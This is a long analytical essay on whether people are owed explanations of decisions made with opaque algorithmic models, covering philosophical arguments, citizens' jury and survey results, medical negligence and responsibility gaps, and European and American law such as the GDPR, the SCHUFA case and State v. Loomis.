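Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people are owed explanations of decisions about them. She begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. used to score its teachers when deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the model. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure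 it could not explain.

Vredenburgh thinks that Josef K. and the teachers lacked what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a group of three abilities: to have a say in the rules, to plan one's life so as to meet them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers and lenders.
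2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing explanations is one that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
5. So people have a right to explanations, and the institutions have a duty to provide them.

Vredenburgh's argument applies to an impenetrable bureaucracy as much as to an opaque model, so it doesn't set a double standard. People can object to a rule, or to how an official applied it, only if they know the rules and the main reasons for them. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally helps people meet the rules, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh doesn't ask institutions to reveal every step of a calculation.

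Critics can challenge the third premise by arguing that individuals may not need to understand a model if experts regularly audit it for unfairness. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint.

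Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks few of them would have seen what the score meant. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that credit scores are probably a poor sign of it. She needs to know the employer's reasons before she can see what is wrong with them.

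This is a good objection to giving applicants raw evidence and leaving them to interpret it, but a weaker objection to audits. An auditor has the expertise that applicants lack, and can protect people who would never think of complaining. But if a bank lent to a random sample of the people its model rejects and learned that 300 of every 1,000 would have repaid, a rejected applicant still wouldn't know whether she was one of them.

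The fourth premise also faces a difficulty, because a simple explanation of a complicated model may leave out what mattered to the decision, and a full one may be useful only to experts. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a general description of the rules and giving people free expert help of the kind welfare caseworkers used to provide.

She supports this with the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half, the system would calculate her income as $1,000 every fortnight, and could bill her for benefits she had correctly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without seeing the calculation for their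 own case.

But the fault in Robodebt was a single step of division that anyone could understand, and a neural network may have no such rule to publish. For these models, Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. This has the same problem as other post hoc explanations, because someone who meets all the simpler model's requirements may still be refused under the opaque one.

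She accepts that some decisions are too important for an approximate explanation. She would not let institutions use an opaque procedure to assign punishments or entitlements if it prevents people from finding out how to comply with the rules. For benefits such as jobs, she would allow vaguer explanations, provided that all applicants are equally well placed to use them. Her argument gives much less support to a right to have a diagnosis explained, because patients cannot change what disease they have by complying with rules.

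In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, whether of a specific decision or a more general one. Critics of such a right often say it would demand more openness than companies, public bodies or even scientists now provide. Vredenburgh can reply that some laws already require reasons, for example when an American lender refuses credit. She also agrees that explanations are sometimes the wrong remedy. If lenders had to use several different scoring models, a refusal by one of them would matter less, and so would the reasons for it.

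### What contesting a decision requires

Vredenburgh's three abilities need different information. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) focuses on the ability to get a decision changed. In their view, a person can contest a decision if she has information on which she can base a demand that the institution revoke it. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove one.

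Many developers hope to provide reasons through counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in a person's details that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A computer can find such changes by running the model repeatedly, so these explanations are easy to produce, even for opaque models.

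Advice on what to change can help someone who wants to do better next time. But it assumes that the decision was right, and someone who contests the decision thinks it was wrong. Huang and Grote point out that planning ahead and contesting a decision require almost opposite information. An applicant who is planning ahead needs to know what she can change, such as her savings, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her race or sex made a difference.

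Even a truthful answer about whether race or sex changed a decision can mislead. Suppose an employer interviews anyone who scores at least 10 points on a hiring model, and the model adds one point for being white and one for being a man. A Black woman scores 8. If the employer changes only her race or only her sex in the model, her score rises to 9, which is still too low for an interview. The discrimination shows up only if the employer changes both. With five forbidden features, each with two possible values, there are 31 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

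The employer also has an interest in choosing which changes to mention. It could truthfully tell the woman that another year's experience would have got her an interview. Huang and Grote would therefore let people question the model themselves, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. This would require a limit on the number of questions, because someone who asked enough might be able to copy the model or work out private information about other people.

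If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, a counterfactual explanation will expose the mistake only if it happens to mention debt. Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record and asking her to correct it, which doesn't require explaining the model.

An accurate model can also be wrong about someone whose record is correct. A lender's model might treat frequent job changes as a sign of risk, which could be a good rule for most people but a bad one for a junior doctor whose training moves her between hospitals every six months. To challenge the decision, she has to know that the job changes counted against her. She also needs someone who can understand why they shouldn't and has the authority to change the decision.

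People can therefore contest many of an opaque model's decisions if they can see their records, test the model and reach such a person. This works best for models that use named facts such as income. Knowing what would have happened if a few hundred pixels had been darker doesn't help someone contest the reading of a scan, so she would be better off asking for a second reading.

### Justifying power to the public

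Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, rather than to the person a decision is about. His argument starts from power, by which he means the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return:

1. Institutions that use AI to decide who gets a visa or a loan, or what people see online, have power over them.
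2. Good results are not normally enough to justify power. Its holders must also follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to use it (authority).
3. Power can't be legitimate or have proper authority unless the public can find out whether it meets these standards.
4. The public can find this out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.

Lazar supports the third premise with an example. A town appoints 1,000 special constables through a computer system that picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. She can't prove that the town appointed her, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. The town has tried to give her authority but failed, because nobody else can confirm her appointment.

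An explanation for the public can usually describe the whole system instead of each decision, and it only has to make sense to a reasonably competent citizen. It should cover the rules the system applies, the data it learned from and who authorised it. Lazar's examples suggest that this can reveal a lot. For instance, governments have left online platforms to enforce copyright, though nobody authorised the platforms to change copyright law. The platforms use software that removes more material than the law requires, because this protects them from being sued.

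A defender of opaque models can accept that a government should publish a model's purpose, training data, error rates and the names of the officials responsible for it. The government could do this even if nobody could follow the model's calculations. Lazar agrees that this information helps a great deal, but he also wants the public to know that a system reaches its decisions for the right reasons. He compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a man who runs his life by his horoscope. Lazar thinks that even if the man's life happens to go well, he has less control over it than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

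The comparison doesn't quite fit a model that has passed good tests. Unlike the man with the horoscope, a community that has seen the test results has reason to expect the model to work, much as a patient on lithium has reason to expect the drug to work. But the public might reject things that test results don't show. Someone had to decide what the model should predict, and how many innocent people it may accuse to catch one fraudster. These are political choices, and Lazar is right that officials should have to defend them, which they can do without inspecting the model.

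### Planning a life and choosing a treatment

Buijsman summarises two other arguments that rest on autonomy, people's control over their own lives. In 2022, the philosopher Bram Vaassen argued that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals, because they have to know how their choices affect what happens to them. An opaque decision hides this. A graduate who doesn't know why employers keep rejecting her can't tell whether to take another course, move to another city or give up.

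A company could instead advise her on what to change, telling her, for example, that one more internship would have got her an interview, without explaining anything else about its model. But Huang and Grote describe several ways such advice can fail. It may require something impossible, such as being three years younger. It may treat her details as independent when they aren't, so that following it changes something else that counts against her. An unpaid internship, for instance, might leave a gap in her earnings record. The company may also have replaced the model by the time she has followed the advice. Such advice could serve much of Vaassen's purpose, but only if the company committed to it, for example by promising to interview anyone who followed it within a year.

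The other argument concerns medical decisions that doctors and patients make together. Berman Chan argued in 2023 that doctors can't treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Chan reasons that patients have a right to share in decisions about their bodies, and that they can't do so if they hear only a conclusion.

London's history of medicine suggests the reply that patients could decide for themselves about lithium or aspirin without knowing how the drugs worked. They needed to know the likely benefits and risks, and the alternatives. A well-tested opaque model can supply the odds of benefit and harm.

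This reply is convincing when a model estimates what will happen, but not when the model recommends what to do. In a 1981 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, about a fifth of volunteers said that for cancer of the larynx they would choose radiotherapy over surgery to keep their voice, although it gave them a lower chance of survival. A model built to maximise survival would recommend surgery to all of them. If nobody can tell a patient what the recommendation was meant to achieve, somebody else has made a choice that belonged to her. If the model only estimates her chances with each treatment, she can make that choice herself, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at the figures.

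### What members of the public prefer

The two UK citizens' juries offer some evidence of how people weigh such claims. In February 2019, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports, the 36 jurors heard from expert witnesses and then chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. These involved diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and judging whether offenders were likely to reoffend. The jurors voted as follows:

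| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

In the stroke scenario, jurors thought accuracy would save lives, and one noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. In the recruitment scenario, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was a single best person for a job, and they thought feedback would help applicants improve. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted officers to be able to discuss the decision with the offender, and some doubted that a computer could judge anyone's potential to reoffend. They also worried more about biased data in the non-medical scenarios.

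One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know only that you have won. The comparison is persuasive for the patient who gets the kidney. But patients still on the waiting list might want an explanation, and Vredenburgh's argument seems to apply to them, because they depend on an institution for something they can't get elsewhere.

The design may have encouraged the difference between the scenarios. The witnesses on medicine included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke patients. The witnesses on the other two scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts, so jurors didn't hear from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. The recruitment result came mostly from one jury. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle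 of the three options, but in Manchester the votes split equally among all three.

Nussberger and colleagues surveyed many more people but gave them much less time to think. In their first study, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, the average rating across all uses was about 3.7.

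People in these studies were most willing to give up explanations in exchange for accuracy when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. The jurors put accuracy first for kidney transplants too, but not for criminal justice, where the stakes are also high. Five days of discussion may have changed their minds, or people may think about punishment differently from other important decisions.

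Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of about 4,000 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, only about one in ten said the most accurate decision mattered more than an explanation. That question was about AI decisions in general, and people who picture a particular operation or transplant may answer differently.

These preferences are evidence of what people are owed, because Vredenburgh's argument depends on which interests people have and what burdens they could reasonably refuse. If almost nobody wanted to know how a hospital diagnosed a stroke, it would be hard to argue that withholding the explanation wrongs them. But a majority can't waive another person's claim to an explanation. Most jurors could expect to need a hospital, but few could expect to be defendants, so even a unanimous vote for the unexplained system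 in criminal justice would not have settled what a defendant was owed. People may also underestimate how much they would want an explanation after something went wrong.

Even if people are owed reasons for decisions about them, they can usually waive that claim. A hospital could let each patient choose between the more accurate opaque model and a doctor who can explain her reasoning, and most might choose the model. A court can't solve the problem as easily by letting the defendant choose, because victims and the public also have an interest in the decision.

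### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes a way to use opaque models and still give people reasons for decisions. He thinks the final decision must be explainable, but an opaque model may contribute to it as long as people can justify the decision without referring to the model. This rules out the common arrangement in which the model proposes a decision and a person only checks it.

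One of his examples is a health insurer that uses a model to score every claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and regularly checks a sample of them. An employee assesses each remaining claim without help from the AI. People who are paid have nothing to contest, and every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

Another example is a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help distinguish them. Doctors then diagnose the patient from the test results, so they can explain the diagnosis to the patient and to each other. They don't have to say why the system suggested a particular test, because the result is useful evidence whether or not they know the reason.

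In both cases the model can still affect people in ways that nobody can explain. If it sends more of one group's valid claims for review, those people will wait longer for their money, and the employee who pays them won't know why. An auditor could discover the disparity by comparing waiting times. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the test that would have found an infection, the other tests may give the doctor good reasons for her diagnosis, but she may still be wrong.

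The proposal can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims and the model approves 700 of them. If employees decide the other 300 with 80% accuracy, and the model would have decided them with 90% accuracy, using employees causes 30 extra errors. In return, everyone whose claim is refused gets a reason and a person to argue with. That may be a fair exchange for insurance claims, where a successful appeal can correct a mistake, but it would be much worse if the errors were missed cancers.

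The insurer's arrangement also works only if the insurer can pay one claim without refusing another. If kidneys automatically went to the patients a model scored highest, every approval would leave someone else on the waiting list, and nobody could tell that person why.

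## Who answers for a wrong decision

A patient who doesn't get a kidney may want reasons even if the decision was right. When a decision turns out to be wrong, people also expect someone to answer for it. That can mean explaining and defending the decision, facing a sanction if the conduct behind it was bad enough, repairing the harm, or changing the practice so that the mistake doesn't happen again. A model's opacity makes some of these much harder than others.

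### A cancer that a radiologist missed

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a chest X-ray before a knee operation, and a radiologist reports it as normal. Fourteen months later he coughs up blood, and doctors find a lung cancer that has spread. The first X-ray showed a two-centimetre shadow behind his heart.

The hospital asks the radiologist why she missed the shadow. She says the heart hid most of it and she didn't compare the X-ray with an older one. That may not be the real reason, since people often misidentify the causes of their own judgments (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). But her colleagues can check that the older X-ray was available, that it shows no shadow, and that the department's rules required her to compare the two.

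A radiologist who misses a shadow on an X-ray does not necessarily deserve a sanction, because competent doctors make mistakes. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did and whether that opinion has a logical basis. The hospital could mix the X-ray with 50 others and show them to ten other radiologists. If seven of them also miss the shadow, it would be hard to call her careless, whatever she was thinking. Her thinking matters more if someone suspects that she signed the report without opening the image, but even then the computer's log is better evidence than her word.

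To repair the harm, somebody has to pay for his care and his family's lost income. He usually has to prove in court that the radiologist was negligent and that an earlier diagnosis would have helped him. Some countries also have no-fault schemes that pay for certain medical injuries without proof of negligence.

Her explanation is most useful for changing practice. The department can set the computer to open the older X-ray automatically, and a colleague can check her next 200 reports.

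### The same cancer, cleared by a model

Suppose that an opaque model cleared the X-ray and no radiologist looked at it. Nobody can say in medical terms why the model missed the shadow, but if the hospital kept good records, its medical director can still explain why no radiologist saw the X-ray. The model gave it a score of 0.28, and the hospital sends only scores of 0.30 or more to a radiologist. The director chose that threshold knowing that the model would miss 8% of cancers, compared with 12% for the radiologists it replaced. A threshold of 0.25 would have caught this cancer but sent another 2,000 healthy people for scans every year. The director can defend that choice if the patient disputes it.

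She has then answered for the policy, but not for his case. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that evidence about a system's overall performance cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. The hospital can again show the X-ray to ten radiologists. If all ten see the shadow immediately, the patient has good reason to complain that the model failed at something easy, even though it misses fewer cancers overall.

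Determining who answers for a wrong decision depends on records that a computer system may not keep. A doctor can usually say something about a diagnosis months later, but a model's developers have to decide in advance what it will store. To reconstruct the decision, the hospital needs the image, the model version, the score and the threshold. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that if a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, English courts may assume that the information would have counted against it. This would stop a hospital or developer from benefiting in court from its own poor records.

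Nobody can punish the model, so any sanction has to fall on people. The developer may have hidden poor test results, or the hospital may have used the model on a kind of X-ray it was never tested on. Documents can prove either without anyone following the model's calculation. If the patient suspects that his race affected the answer, nobody can simply change that detail in an X-ray and run the model again, as they could with a loan application. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that testing a face-reading system for bias against women would require a man's face and a woman's face that were otherwise the same.

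Whether a patient is compensated depends on what the harm was, what caused it and whether somebody can pay. The model's reasoning matters only if the law makes the patient prove how the model went wrong.

Following the model's reasoning would help most with preventing the next error. Without it, the hospital can still collect old X-rays of cancers behind the heart and count how many the model misses. If it misses 24 of 60, the developer can retrain it on more examples of them, and until then radiologists can check that area on every X-ray. But if the model misses these cancers no more often than others, the hospital still won't know whether the miss was bad luck or part of a pattern that nobody has thought of.

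### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
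2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.
3. A machine that goes on learning changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict what it will do.
4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.

Matthias describes a lift that learns to reduce waiting times but strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. He also describes a neural network that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer for a false alarm, since missing a cancer would be worse. An expert can't check every diagnosis either, because the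 network is meant for places that don't have one. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The cancer example suggests that the gap is narrower than he thinks. The designers couldn't predict which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they knew some would. They chose that kind of error over missed cancers, and they can answer for that choice. Many medical models also stay fixed between updates instead of learning from each patient, so developers can test the version that doctors will use.

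Even after good testing, a model can make an individual error that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias himself describes a case like this that involves no machine learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The case is similar when a model misses a cancer that most radiologists would also have missed. Such cases existed before opaque models, though these models may make them more common.

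### Developers, hospitals and strict liability

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviews several proposals for filling the gap in responsibility. Some philosophers regard even a learning system as a tool and hold its designers and users responsible for what it does. Others suggest that someone with enough authority could accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do for accidents. A more controversial idea is to hold the AI itself responsible. Critics reply that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless, and that the AI couldn't compensate the man with lung cancer unless it had money.

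Developers are the obvious people to answer for the training data and for weaknesses they knew about, and they can correct every copy of a model. But the hospital decides which patients the model is used on, what threshold to set, and whether anyone keeps checking it. Each could blame the other, leaving the patient to work out who was at fault. A simple solution is to let the patient claim compensation from the hospital, which can then recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it.

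Strict liability requires the person who caused an injury to pay whether or not they were careless, so, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, the defendant's reasons are irrelevant. Under American product liability law, for example, someone injured by a badly designed product can win without showing how the manufacturer chose the design.

A new EU directive on product liability requires courts to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that one is likely. It applies to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The presumption directly addresses opacity, but the injured person still has to argue that the model was defective. A model that misses 8% of cancers may not be defective if its instructions stated that rate.

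Lawmakers could make developers pay for every miss, but this might discourage hospitals from using the better model. Suppose a model misses 10 cancers in 10,000 scans, radiologists miss 15, and compensation is $200,000 per miss. If the developer pays for all 10, that adds $200 to the price of a scan. If the radiologists pay only for misses caused by negligence, perhaps three of the 15, that adds $60. The safer option would be more expensive only because its developer had to pay for a larger share of its errors. A scheme that compensated every patient with a missed cancer, whether a model or a radiologist missed it, would avoid this.

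Explanations may also lead people to blame the wrong party. Lima and colleagues argue that when an algorithm appears to give reasons, people may blame it and overlook its developers. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. People may also blame the person the decision was about, wrongly assuming that an explanation gave that person control over it. Lima and colleagues infer these effects from research on how people assign blame and do not test them directly. The risk is still a good reason for an institution to name the person responsible for the model next to any explanation it gives.

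### Blaming the expert in the middle

A hospital could avoid the gap by having a doctor sign every report, but that risks blaming her for errors she had no fair chance of catching. If she signs 300 of the model's reports in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in the same way the operator takes the blame when the whole system fails.

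In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but investigators also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had not classified her as a pedestrian, they found.

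The hospital's test with ten radiologists can also help determine who is responsible, if they get the same answer from the model and the same 96 seconds. If most of them would also have signed the report, the problem lies with whoever designed the job.

American juries decide many malpractice cases, and experiments suggest that they may judge a doctor partly by what the AI said. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The following shares sided with the patient:

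| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. She got little or no protection if an AI had also missed the problem, but she looked much worse if it had found it. Telling jurors about false alarms removed this harm to her case for the brain bleed, but the smaller change for lung cancer could be due to chance. Participants answered individually, without deliberating as a real jury would.

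In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued therefore has some reason to follow the AI, even when she suspects it is wrong. In radiology, her safest legal course might be to act on every alarm, which would put healthy patients through extra tests.

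### Whether the law will require the better model

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that American malpractice law will eventually push doctors to rely much more on such models. A doctor has to show the skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty, and what counts as competent changes with technology. An MRI scanner can cost $3 million, yet failing to use one is often malpractice. A diagnostic model is easier to adopt, because a hospital can send images to a computer anywhere and the patient needs no new procedure. Once a model is demonstrably better than doctors, a hospital that relies on doctors alone will be choosing the higher risk of error, and courts will call that negligent unless the model is very expensive.

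A doctor who overrules such a model takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". In the earlier example, an expert who always kept her own answer would be wrong in 18 of the 26 cases where she and the model disagreed. Each of those 18 patients could show a court a record of the model's correct answer. Insurers would press her to stop overruling the model, and the hospital might then question whether it still needed her.

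Froomkin and colleagues worry that a model's mistakes could then persist. Suppose the model consistently misdiagnoses one set of symptoms, and every doctor treats those patients as it recommends. The records will contain no patients who had the right treatment, so nobody may notice the mistake, and developers will have no data from which a later model could learn to correct it. With few specialists left, few people will be able to look for it.

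They therefore want the law to require both the model and meaningful review by a doctor. They also consider protecting doctors who overrule the model, except in cases of gross negligence, but think this would encourage too many overrides. They admit that their proposal is expensive and might leave some patients unable to afford care. Under it, today's patients would also have to accept some worse decisions, if doctors overrule the model badly, so that future patients can have better models. That may be justified, but the usual reason for keeping doctors involved is that they protect the patient in front of them.

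Berz rejects the first step of this argument, at least in English law. Negligence depends on what a reasonable doctor would do with the information available, and a model that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question or do well for a particular patient. Its average accuracy can also hide harm to minorities. She thinks a duty to use a model arises only when regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which advises the health service in England on treatments) has endorsed it, and doctors know what it was designed for and where it fails. After that, unease alone would not justify a doctor's decision not to use it.

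The disagreement is therefore mostly about what has to happen before the duty begins. Froomkin and colleagues assume that a model has been proved superior, while Berz asks who should decide that it has. Her question is more practical, because doctors can't be expected to evaluate a neural network themselves.

Berz adds that a doctor can have a duty to follow a particular answer only if the doctor is able to understand, in clinical terms, why the model gave it, for instance through SHAP or a saliency map. This condition is the weaker part of her proposal. Saliency maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model in the *JAMA* experiment, so such an explanation could legally bind a doctor to follow an answer without helping the doctor judge it.

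### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a model may decide alone, whether or not anyone can inspect the model. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the National Law Review, the exceptions include consent and decisions that are necessary for a contract. Even then, people can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for health data, so a hospital that let a model clear X-rays by itself would probably need each patient's explicit consent or a law that allowed it.

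In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide who makes an automated decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. But according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank alone would have had to answer for a calculation that only SCHUFA knew. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as prohibiting such decisions in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

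Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of other scores so that she could check the result.

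According to the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see.

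A model's complexity is therefore no excuse for failing to explain it, but the ruling does not ban complex models. A company can give counterfactual explanations even for an opaque model. It is less clear whether a simpler model that imitates the opaque one would be acceptable, since its principles may not be the ones the company actually applied.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers many high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, even when a person makes the final decision. It mostly leaves out medical diagnosis, because the Act regulates medical devices under a different list. It therefore wouldn't help the man with lung cancer.

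Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that came into force a week earlier, postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal postponed only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so that wording left its date unchanged. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and people may find it hard to use until the rules defining them apply.

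### Credit, sentencing and teachers in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Act, saying that an applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant. The commentary also lets a lender choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below applicants who only just passed.

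Giving specific reasons for a credit denial is easy with a points score. With a neural network, the lender has to estimate how much each factor counted. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a circular saying that lenders can't use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate reasons. It warned that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a general retreat from guidance. The duty to state specific reasons still applies, however the Bureau now treats the circular, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation.

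American courts have reached different results when people argued that a secret score violated their constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after the software COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers and records used to calculate the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court said a score must not determine a sentence, and judges must receive written warnings about the score's limits, including its secrecy.

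In 2017, a federal court in Texas ruled on a lawsuit by Houston teachers against their school district. The district used a private company's secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers couldn't check their scores, and their own expert couldn't reproduce them despite having much more access to the software. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because this could change other teachers' scores. The judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He accepted that the company could keep its software secret, but said the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

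Courts gave more protection to teachers at risk of losing their jobs than to Loomis, who faced prison. The main legal difference is that his score was one consideration among several, while a teacher's score could be enough to end her job. That difference matters only to the extent that judges are willing to disagree with the score. The Court of Justice examined that kind of willingness in SCHUFA, while the Wisconsin court largely assumed it.

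Both American cases also involved secrecy, which disclosure could have cured. The teachers needed a way to check their scores, and a school district could provide one for an opaque model by letting an independent expert rerun it on corrected data. None of these rules bans opaque models outright, though some would rule out particular uses:

| Rule or case | When it rules out an opaque model | What it otherwise requires |
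|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | When the model decides alone and no exception applies, as for any automated system | A person who can hear a challenge |
| GDPR, Article 15 | When nobody can describe how it used the person's data | A plain account of the data used and how they affected the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | When nobody can give the main elements of the decision | An explanation of those elements and of the system's role |
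| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | When the lender can't identify the true reasons for a refusal | The specific main reasons |
| *State v. Loomis* | When the score determines the sentence | Warnings to the judge and other reasons for the sentence |
| Houston teachers' case | Possibly, when an unverifiable score can cost someone a job | A meaningful way to check the score |

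## Decisions that can be checked and decisions with no agreed right answer

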